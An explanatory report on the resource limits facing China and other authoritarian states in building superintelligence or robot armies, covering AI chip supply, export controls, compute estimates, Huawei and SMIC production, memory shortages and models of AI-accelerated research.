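# Whether authoritarian states can build superintelligence or robot armies: the resource limits on China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the Gulf monarchies

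## What the question asks and how a state's capacity is measured

Companies need large amounts of specialised chips, electricity and money to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A large robotic force would also need many factories. A handful of countries hold most of these resources, and the United States and its allies restrict the sale of several of them. The question, which is as much about industry as about software, is whether an authoritarian state, especially one hostile to the United States, could gather enough to build superintelligence or a robot army.

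This report mainly covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. American export law treats them as a group. VOA reported that a November 2026 rule on renting advanced chips remotely applies to those four and Cuba. China is the only US adversary near the frontier in AI, and it leads the world in making robots. The report also considers the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which are autocracies too, but are American partners with ample money and energy and get their chips with US government permission. Comparing them with Russia or Iran helps to separate the effects of authoritarian rule from the effects of being targeted by American export rules.

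### What counts as superintelligence, and as a robot army

Superintelligence means AI that does nearly all intellectual work far better than the best human experts. This is much harder than outperforming experts in one field, and no publicly known system can do it. The definition is close to ordinary usage, in which the term refers to a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

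Since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general. President Trump called for the change in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, shows that the new term covers exactly what US law already calls AI, which is roughly any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. The order also gave officials 60 days to propose a new legal definition, so the meaning may change again. Meanwhile, Giella found agencies using both terms,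 sometimes on the same web page. When an American official in late 2026 talks about the race for super intelligence, the subject is usually AI in general. Spelling is a rough guide to the intended meaning, since the technology industry mostly writes "superintelligence" and the administration mostly writes "super intelligence".

A robot army means a force of at least hundreds of thousands of machines that do most of what soldiers do, with little moment-to-moment human control. Remotely piloted drones don't count, however many a state has, because a person steers each one over a radio or fibre-optic link. Flying 300,000 at once would take about 300,000 pilots, so they would not solve a shortage of soldiers. Drones that steer themselves for the last stretch to a target are somewhere in between. Factory robots don't count either, because the typical one is an arm bolted to the floor, repeating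 a programmed motion in a space that engineers have arranged around it. However, a country with many such arms has a head start in making machines that could fight.

### The argument that these states cannot do it

The case for thinking that a given state cannot build either thing runs in five steps:

1. Superintelligence needs a very large amount of compute, the computing capacity available to train and run AI models.
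2. Compute on that scale needs advanced chips, money and electrical power.
3. A robot army needs capable AI, factories, components such as motors and gearboxes, and a chip on board each machine.
4. The state lacks at least one of these.
5. It cannot buy, steal or borrow the lack away.

The first three claims are about technology, so each is either true for every country or false for every country. The last two have to be assessed separately for each state and for a given date. The assessment also depends on which resource a state lacks, since a country without advanced chips would struggle to build either superintelligence or a robot army, while a country without motors would struggle only with the robots.

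Any of the steps could fail. The evidence that superintelligence needs a lot of compute comes from the models companies have built so far, which have taken more and better chips with each generation. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, give an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported 25,000 newer ones for GPT-4 in 2023. That trend may not extend to a system nobody has built, and a much more efficient training method could break it. The chips may not have to be advanced, either. A state with cheap electricity and a large budget might make up for worse chips by using more of them, at least up to a point.

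The claim about robots assumes that a machine needs capable AI to do most of a soldier's job. Narrower software on cheaper processors may be enough. An assessment of what a state lacks can also go out of date within a few years, because states build new factories and power stations.

The final step is probably the most vulnerable. A state can smuggle in chips or rent chips abroad over the internet. It can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. It can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, or try to steal the stronger model's parameters. Any model obtained in these ways is a version of an AI that someone else built first. Whether it is good enough depends on how far behind it is and whether the state has the hardware to run it at scale.

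### Training, running and the chips that do both

That last condition depends on the difference between training a model and running it. In training, a developer feeds the model data and adjusts its parameters, which are billions of numbers or more, until its outputs improve. Thousands of chips work together for weeks or months and exchange results constantly, so they need fast connections to each other. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the fixed parameters to compute a response to each question or each step of a task, and many separate groups of chips can share that work. A state that steals a finished superintelligence doesn't have to train it but still needs chips to run it, and with few chips it could run only a few copies at once. A robot also needs its chip either on board or at the other end of a radio link, which an enemy can jam.

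An AI chip is a processor made for this kind of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, divides it into three parts:

- Logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the calculating.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is memory in stacks, placed right beside the logic, that supplies data fast enough to keep the logic busy.
- Advanced packaging joins the two on a single base. In Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, the package puts the processor alongside six memory stacks.

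A shortage of any one part holds up the whole chip. In late 2025, memory was perhaps the scarcest part, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of this memory. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan.

To make logic chips, a factory coats a silicon disc with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, etches away the exposed pattern and repeats the cycle for each layer, over hundreds of steps. Grunewald and Phenicie define yield as the percentage of chips without defects. A factory with many machines but poor yield can produce few working chips, so the number of machines is a poor measure of output.

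Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines use light of a much shorter wavelength than older machines do, so they can print finer features on a chip. Finer features allow more calculation from the same area of silicon and the same electricity. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Without EUV, China cannot effectively go below 7 nm, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 and has since reached 2 nm.

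Export controls keep those machines, and many of the chips, out of reach. A company in the United States or an allied country needs a licence to sell certain items to listed countries, and the government can refuse it. Early American measures covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies, such as the Chinese electronics firm Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department extended the controls to advanced AI chips generally. It tightened them a year later, added the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025, and partly loosened them later that year. Controls on finished chips limit what a country can buy now, while controls on tools and memory limit what it can make later. The effects of tool and memory controls also take much longer to undo if Washington changes its policy, because a chip factory takes years to build and longer to run well.

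Money and electricity are easier to estimate. At the H100's release price of $34,000, a million of them would cost $34 billion, excluding servers and construction. A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a data centre's total draw at roughly twice that of its chips. A million such chips therefore need about two gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors.

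### Counting a country's compute

Chips differ so much in computing power that a count of them is nearly useless, so the common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e). To convert a chip count to H100e, Epoch AI divides the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (simple arithmetic on low-precision numbers) by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so one million TPUv7s are about 2.3 million H100e.

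H100e measures rated performance, which can understate or overstate China's computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts nearly 1.5 million H20s in China as only about 224,000 H100e, because the H20 is poor at raw arithmetic. But the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth, which arguably makes it better than an H100 for running models. A total in H100e may overstate the capacity of Huawei's chips, because outsiders have little independent evidence of how much of their rated performance the chips deliver in use.

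Compute can also be measured as a stock or a flow. The stock is all the compute in existence at a given date, about 20 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025. The flow is what factories add each quarter, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If growth like that continues, about 60% of all the compute ever sold will be less than a year old at any moment, and a country that stopped acquiring chips would see its share of the world's stock fall by more than half in twelve months. A large stock is therefore a weak guide to future capacity if the flow behind it is small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main domestic supplier, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

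A chip's owner, location and user can also be in different countries. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, rent almost all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks who owns chips, not who uses them. An American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi counts towards the UAE's total by location and America's by ownership. If a Chinese firm rents chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean company, neither method counts them towards China's total.

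These distinctions explain most of the disagreement over China's share of world compute, for which published figures run from 5% to 15%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest figure, with Chinese companies owning just over 5% of the stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives about 10%, using customs records and production data to work out where chips have ended up since 2022. ChinaTalk tried to count all the chips Chinese users can reach, including rented ones, and got 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of the 20 million. The highest figure, 15%, comes from Epoch AI's May 2025 survey of large computing clusters.

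| Estimate | China's share | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | just over 5% | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies own, end of 2025 | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, smaller Chinese chipmakers |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | about 10% | Compute that has ended up in China since 2022, Chinese-made chips included | Chips rented abroad |
| ChinaTalk | about 14% | Bought, smuggled, home-made and remotely rented chips | Chips that have since burnt out (it still counts them) |
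| Epoch AI, clusters | 15% | Performance of surveyed clusters in China, May 2025 | Clusters outside the survey |

The first three figures are more consistent than they look. Smuggling accounts for much of the gap between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled stock at 660,000 H100e at the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's total. China's smaller chipmakers add roughly another 1%, by ChinaTalk's counts. Adding these to the 5% gives 9%, the same as ChinaTalk's own total without rented chips. The match with the customs-based 10% may be partly luck, as the methods and dates differ, but it suggests that the analysts are counting roughly the same hardware. Rented compute, at about one million H100e, accounts for the rest of the gap to 14%.

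The cluster figure deserves the least weight now because it is the oldest, it depends on which clusters the researchers could identify, and the share China owns has been falling.

These numbers are uncertain. The 90% range for smuggling is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, and at the high end most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. ChinaTalk's range for China's total is 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9% to 24% of the world's stock. A second ChinaTalk analyst separately estimated how much compute Chinese models would need for training and use, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. This agreement makes the figure somewhat more credible, but ChinaTalk presents the first estimate as accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

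The 14% figure is the best available measure of what Chinese laboratories can work with today. A figure near 10% better reflects what China would have left if the United States managed to cut off rented chips, so it is more relevant to a project that Washington would want to stop. The American lead is large on any of the measures. The United States had about three-quarters of surveyed cluster performance, five times China's share. It has received 72% of the compute delivered since 2022, about seven times as much as China. The five largest American cloud and internet companies alone own about fourteen times as much compute as China.

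## What the leading American AI programmes use

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Chips totalling 20 million H100e had been sold by then, but buyers take weeks or months to install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that closer to 16 million H100e were running, or 12 million if the delay is six months. The stock tripled in 2025. If it grows 2.5 to 3 times in 2026, the total sold will reach 50 or 60 million H100e by the end of that year.

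The companies that build frontier models use less than half of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five developers with the most compute:

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
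| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI alone had about three-fifths as much computing power as all Chinese users together, whose total ChinaTalk estimates at 2.8 million H100e. OpenAI has disclosed that its power capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. Its computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders have to guess how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI, advertising and cloud customers.

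Figures for late 2026 are only forecasts. Some analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of the year. Epoch AI converts this to roughly four times the compute of a year earlier. That would be about seven million H100e for OpenAI and nearly five million for Anthropic. Larger numbers in the news often include capacity that doesn't exist yet. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* covers an April 2026 announcement in which OpenAI counted newly signed contracts towards the total.

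### What it costs

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026, according to company figures in *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). Oracle and SpaceX add roughly $180 billion, although Oracle's figure is for a financial year that ends in May 2027. Most of the money goes on chips and data centres. Oracle and the first four companies together spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

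This spending may not last. In their latest quarter, the five companies spent $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. In a November survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one big cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months.

The developers' own bills are smaller because they mostly rent computing capacity. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least two-thirds of that went on training, research and internal use. Serving paying customers took about a quarter. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be* reports that Anthropic has committed to spending at least $518 billion over a decade,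 about 80% of which it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

### Colossus 2, the largest single site

SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, has had more computing power than any other single site in the world since mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) traces its growth from satellite pictures, estimates of cooling equipment and SpaceX's stock-market filing. SpaceX installed about 110,000 Nvidia processors by October 2025, another 110,000 by April 2026 and at least 220,000 more by June. Together they come to 1.11 million H100e, nearly as much as Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025. The computing hardware needs 946 megawatts (MW), before cooling. The site cost an estimated $35.8 billion, or about $32,000 per H100e. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1.82 million H100e and 1,531 MW by early 2027, bringing the total cost to $58 billion.

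The site's lead is narrow. Ranked by power rather than computing, Anthropic and Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, comes first with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

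SpaceX shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and with Cursor, a maker of coding software, so it is not one giant training machine either. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity there and at the older Colossus 1, according to the filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

### How much compute superintelligence would need

Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would require, and every estimate extends a trend from weaker systems. Some analysts expect the requirement to keep rising with the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that, if training runs keep growing as they have, the largest could soon use the equivalent of around 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. That projection was made before the Colossus 2 data centre reached its present size. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a country can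 assemble 100,000 chips from smuggled, downgraded and domestically made ones, but not the millions that a single model may come to need. On this argument, the compute that matters is the amount one laboratory can bring together, so a national total can mislead in either direction. By pooling its chips, China could for a while do better than its low total suggests.

The companies' behaviour fits this view. Anthropic told investors that demand for advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute", and it has signed compute contracts accordingly. But companies buy compute to stay ahead of each other and to serve customers, so their purchases are weak evidence of the minimum needed for any particular ability. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and running its products.

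Money also limits how long the trend can continue. Total AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the top developers are using most of the world's compute, sustaining fourfold annual growth would require that investment to more than double every year. If superintelligence costs more than this boom can fund, the leaders will slow down, and the countries behind them will have more time to catch up.

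A second group of estimates starts from algorithms, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. These estimates use "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and they assume that half of this progress comes from software. Because software and hardware gains multiply, software's half is the square root of ten, or about threefold a year.

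Suppose a state has a tenth of the leader's compute and neither side adds any. The leader's present model requires ten times what the state has. If that requirement falls to a third each year, it would be 3.3 times what the state has after one year and 1.1 times after two. The state would have enough compute for that model after log 10 ÷ log 3 = 2.1 years, or about 25 months.

The leader is still ahead by a factor of ten, however, because it has spent those 25 months applying the same savings to ten times the hardware. Algorithms that both sides have cannot close the gap, because they multiply both sides' effective compute equally. The state catches up only if its hardware grows faster than the leader's. If it quadrupled its hardware every year while the leader tripled its own, it would catch up in eight years. If both tripled their hardware every year, the state would reach the leader's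 present effective compute in about one year and then stay a year behind indefinitely.

The first two views are compatible, because building a frontier model can become more expensive every year while matching last year's becomes cheaper. How far superintelligence lies beyond today's models is an open question. Suppose it takes 1,000 times the effective compute of today's leader. A leader growing tenfold a year would get there in three years. A state with a tenth of the leader's compute, cut off from new chips and relying only on threefold yearly savings, would need a 10,000-fold gain, which would take a little over eight years. Its two-year lag would grow to more than five years because the leader kept buying hardware.

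These calculations assume that the state learns each new method as soon as the leading company does, so the wait is longer if that company keeps its methods secret. The calculations also leave out the chips needed to run the finished model.

### If AI does the research

The third view is that the amounts above matter less than what happens once AI can do AI research. AI would then produce better AI without waiting for human researchers or new data centres, a process called a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden published a model with the research group Forethought that tried to estimate how large this explosion could be.

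Their model starts when a company has AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. A company with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 such systems. From then on the model holds compute fixed and follows only the software. It has three equations:

- Research input: R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α), where L is the thinking done by researchers and C is the compute for experiments.
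- Improvement in software per unit of time: a × R^λ × S^(1−β), where S is the level of the software.
- Labour: L = dS, because AI now does the thinking, so better software means more of it.

The constants a, b, c and d match the starting rate of progress. The exponent α sets how much thinking contributes relative to experiments. A λ below 1 means researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and a larger β means improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

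Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if λα is larger than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λα/β is above 1. If λα is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. Without a limit, software would become infinitely good in a finite time, so the model lowers r a little at every doubling until r reaches zero at a ceiling on software quality.

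Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing the inputs from ranges. They assumed the first research AI would speed up software progress by 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. For r they used 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, based on how much research effort past efficiency gains had taken. They set the ceiling at 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting point, a range they describe as largely guesswork.

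In about 60% of the model's runs, the explosion packed at least three years of AI progress into one year or less, and in about 20% it packed in at least ten. These years are measured at the recent pace of hardware and software progress combined, so three years is a thousandfold gain in effective compute. The paper describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little weight on the exact numbers.

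The main objection is that experiments need compute. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and if the number of chips stays the same, 30,000 brilliant researchers may spend most of their time waiting to use them. The first equation only partly accounts for this, because it assumes that extra thinking can always make up for scarce experiments, though at a diminishing rate. If thinking cannot replace some minimum number of experiments, progress would stall soon after the start. Erdil and Barnett, whose 2025 paper Davidson and Houlden discuss, doubt that an explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold.

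The objection has some support. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for research and experiments, and less for final training runs. But companies with plenty of chips and few top researchers would use many chips per researcher anyway. The dispute largely depends on how much a far better researcher could learn from one experiment, which is unknown.

A state short of chips is at a disadvantage whichever side of this argument is right. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a state with a tenth of the compute would have about a tenth of the researchers as well as a tenth of the experiments. Its research would be slower, though by less than ten times, because a smaller workforce duplicates less work. And if r is above 1, the leader's head start grows while the explosion lasts, because each software improvement makes the next one come sooner. The state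 could catch up once the leader neared the ceiling, but by then the leader might have had superintelligence for months or years.

### Whether research is already speeding up

Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence of what the leading American AI programmes use beyond what the companies chose to publish. Then METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its November report concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80%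 of it to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this share is highly uncertain.

Access to unreleased models made a difference. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change in pace.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Allowing for such doubts, METR put the true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Staff estimated in quick, informal polls that AI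 made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, and one person's productivity is different from a company's.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The two companies may differ. METR's finding deserves more weight than a company's account of itself, but it covers only one developer over one year. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, so the full automation that Davidson and Houlden's model starts from has not happened. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion.

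If better algorithms arrived twice as fast and spread to everyone, the state with a tenth of the compute in the earlier calculation would wait one year instead of two. But Anthropic is keeping the details of its speed-up secret. A state that has to find the same improvements with weaker AI researchers and fewer chips could fall further behind.

### Chip policy and the timing of superintelligence

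American officials have to set chip policy without knowing whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman argued in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 that many decisions about export controls depend on which of these happens. If superintelligence is achievable, they reasoned, rivals could not copy it quickly, so a lead would be very valuable. In that case, with China racing at full speed, they argued that the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain as far as it can enforce them.

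Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) accepted that the timing matters but drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that progress had levelled off and the leading models had become hard to tell apart. Under strict controls, American firms would then lose their place in the world's largest chip market to Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies were building capable models anyway, one of them entirely on Chinese chips.

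The claim that progress had levelled off now looks wrong, since METR found within the year that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. The commercial argument is stronger, because controls can encourage Chinese chipmakers whether or not superintelligence is near.

Timing also affects which controls matter most. If superintelligence is two or three years away, the contest will depend mainly on chips that exist or are already on order, so sales of finished chips to China matter a great deal. If it is ten or fifteen years away, today's chips will be obsolete, and the controls on chipmaking tools will matter more.

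## China's own AI chips: Huawei, its chipmaker and its memory supply

Export controls on chipmaking tools and memory already limit what China can make at home. Huawei designs the country's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and Epoch AI estimates that it supplies about 80% of domestically made AI compute. SMIC, a contract manufacturer in Shanghai, makes most of the new logic dies. CXMT, China's largest memory company, and a smaller firm called XMC have begun making high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Packaging companies then join the logic dies and memory. China is strong in this step because foreign chip firms have outsourced it there for decades.

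### Printing advanced chips without EUV

SMIC has to print chips with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Their light has a wavelength of 193 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV, so they cannot print an advanced chip's most closely spaced lines in one exposure. SMIC therefore uses multipatterning, which splits the design of one layer into two or more sparser patterns. It prints and etches the first pattern, then prints the next so that its lines fall in the gaps.

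Every extra pattern adds time and expense. The lithography expert Chris Mack explains in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that EUV is cheaper than four or more. Each pattern also has to line up with the ones beneath it, and small errors add up. Designers can allow for the errors by spacing features further apart, but this makes the chip larger, so fewer fit on each silicon wafer. Mack doubts that anyone could make 3 nm or 2 nm chips economically this way.

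SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reported from a teardown of a Huawei phone processor that N+3 had gained density but was still well behind foreign processes in efficiency. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%. TSMC plans to start 1.6 nm-class production by 2028, so Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay roughly twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

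### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

Flaws land more or less at random on a silicon disc, so a large die is more likely to have one than a small die. In the simplest model, the share of good dies, called the yield, is e^(−DA), where D is the number of flaws per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a 70% yield. At the same density of flaws, the yield for an 800 mm² die would be only 12%.

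Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm² each. At the flaw density in Epoch AI's example, 18% of the larger dies and 35% of the smaller ones would work, which would nearly double the working silicon from each wafer. Chipmakers can also rescue some flawed dies by switching off the damaged part. The true yields are not public, but Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cited reports that SMIC's yields at 7 nm were below 50%, compared with 90% for TSMC.

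Huawei could use large dies in the 910C because TSMC made many of them. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies in violation of export controls, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and it is slower at arithmetic than the chip it replaces. McGuire saw this drop in speed as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in volume, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Yield calculations support this reading. But Huawei also used some of the 950's die area for circuits that make it easier to program, which may account for part of the drop.

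### What 1.5 million chips amount to

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It built the figure up from the memory that Huawei could obtain:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory instead of HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
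| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs together come to about 870,000 H100 equivalents, close to Epoch AI's own total of 880,000. Both types of 950 can do 1 petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second) in 8-bit arithmetic. The H100 can do 1.98, so each 950 equals about 0.51 of an H100, and all of them together equal about 540,000. The 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so we compare it at 16 bits, where it has roughly three-quarters of the H100's speed. The 910Cs therefore add about 330,000.

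Nvidia will make an estimated 5.9 million chips in the same year, with the combined compute of 23 million H100s, or almost four H100s per chip. Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's by compute, and only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. A full year of Ascend production provides less compute than SpaceX has installed at Colossus 2. Chips with foreign HBM supply about two-fifths of Huawei's total compute, although they are only a third of the units.

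McGuire had reached similar shares by multiplying the two companies' published chip specifications by assumed production. In the median case, one million Ascends in 2026 would give Huawei under 3% of Nvidia's compute. Two million, which McGuire considered very aggressive, would give it 4%. Epoch AI's unit count is halfway between those two production figures, so Huawei has made more chips than most analysts expected in 2025 without gaining much on Nvidia.

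### The memory shortage

Huawei can sell 750,000 chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because one of the two stages of running a language model depends less on fast memory. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. In the second, decode, it produces the answer piece by piece and has to read the model's parameters again for each piece, so memory speed is usually the limit. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, with memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second (TB/s). The 950DT, designed for decode, has the same logic dies but uses HBM that delivers 4 TB/s.

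Some analysts did not expect Huawei to find so much use for slower memory. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models and predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Their estimate of the Chinese HBM supply, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, is close to Epoch AI's.

China's stock of foreign HBM is running out. Chinese buyers had built up about 13 million stacks by the end of 2024, when American controls took effect. Samsung shipped seven million of those in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The smuggling figures are the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and it treats the result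 as a scenario. Patel and colleagues believed this smuggling route had closed by September 2025.

CXMT is not ready to fill the gap. People who spoke to Reuters said it planned to start limited production of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's B300, around the end of 2026 (The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). But they said only 20% to 30% of what it makes is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of them said CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. Samsung is already selling the next generation, HBM4.

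Prices reflect the shortage. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, wants at least 160,000 of these chips for one data centre, half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that the company lacked "enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China" and had no plan for a full international launch. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* attributes the lack of capacity more to SMIC than to memory.

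SMIC, the only Chinese company that mass-produces 7 nm-class logic, ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Fifteen chip designers are competing for its 7 nm capacity, according to Liang and Li (2026) in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. SMIC's revenue rose again in the third quarter, to a record $3.19 billion. Its accounts are weak evidence about AI processors, however, because Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, attributed the unexpected demand to power-management chips, controllers and specialty memory.

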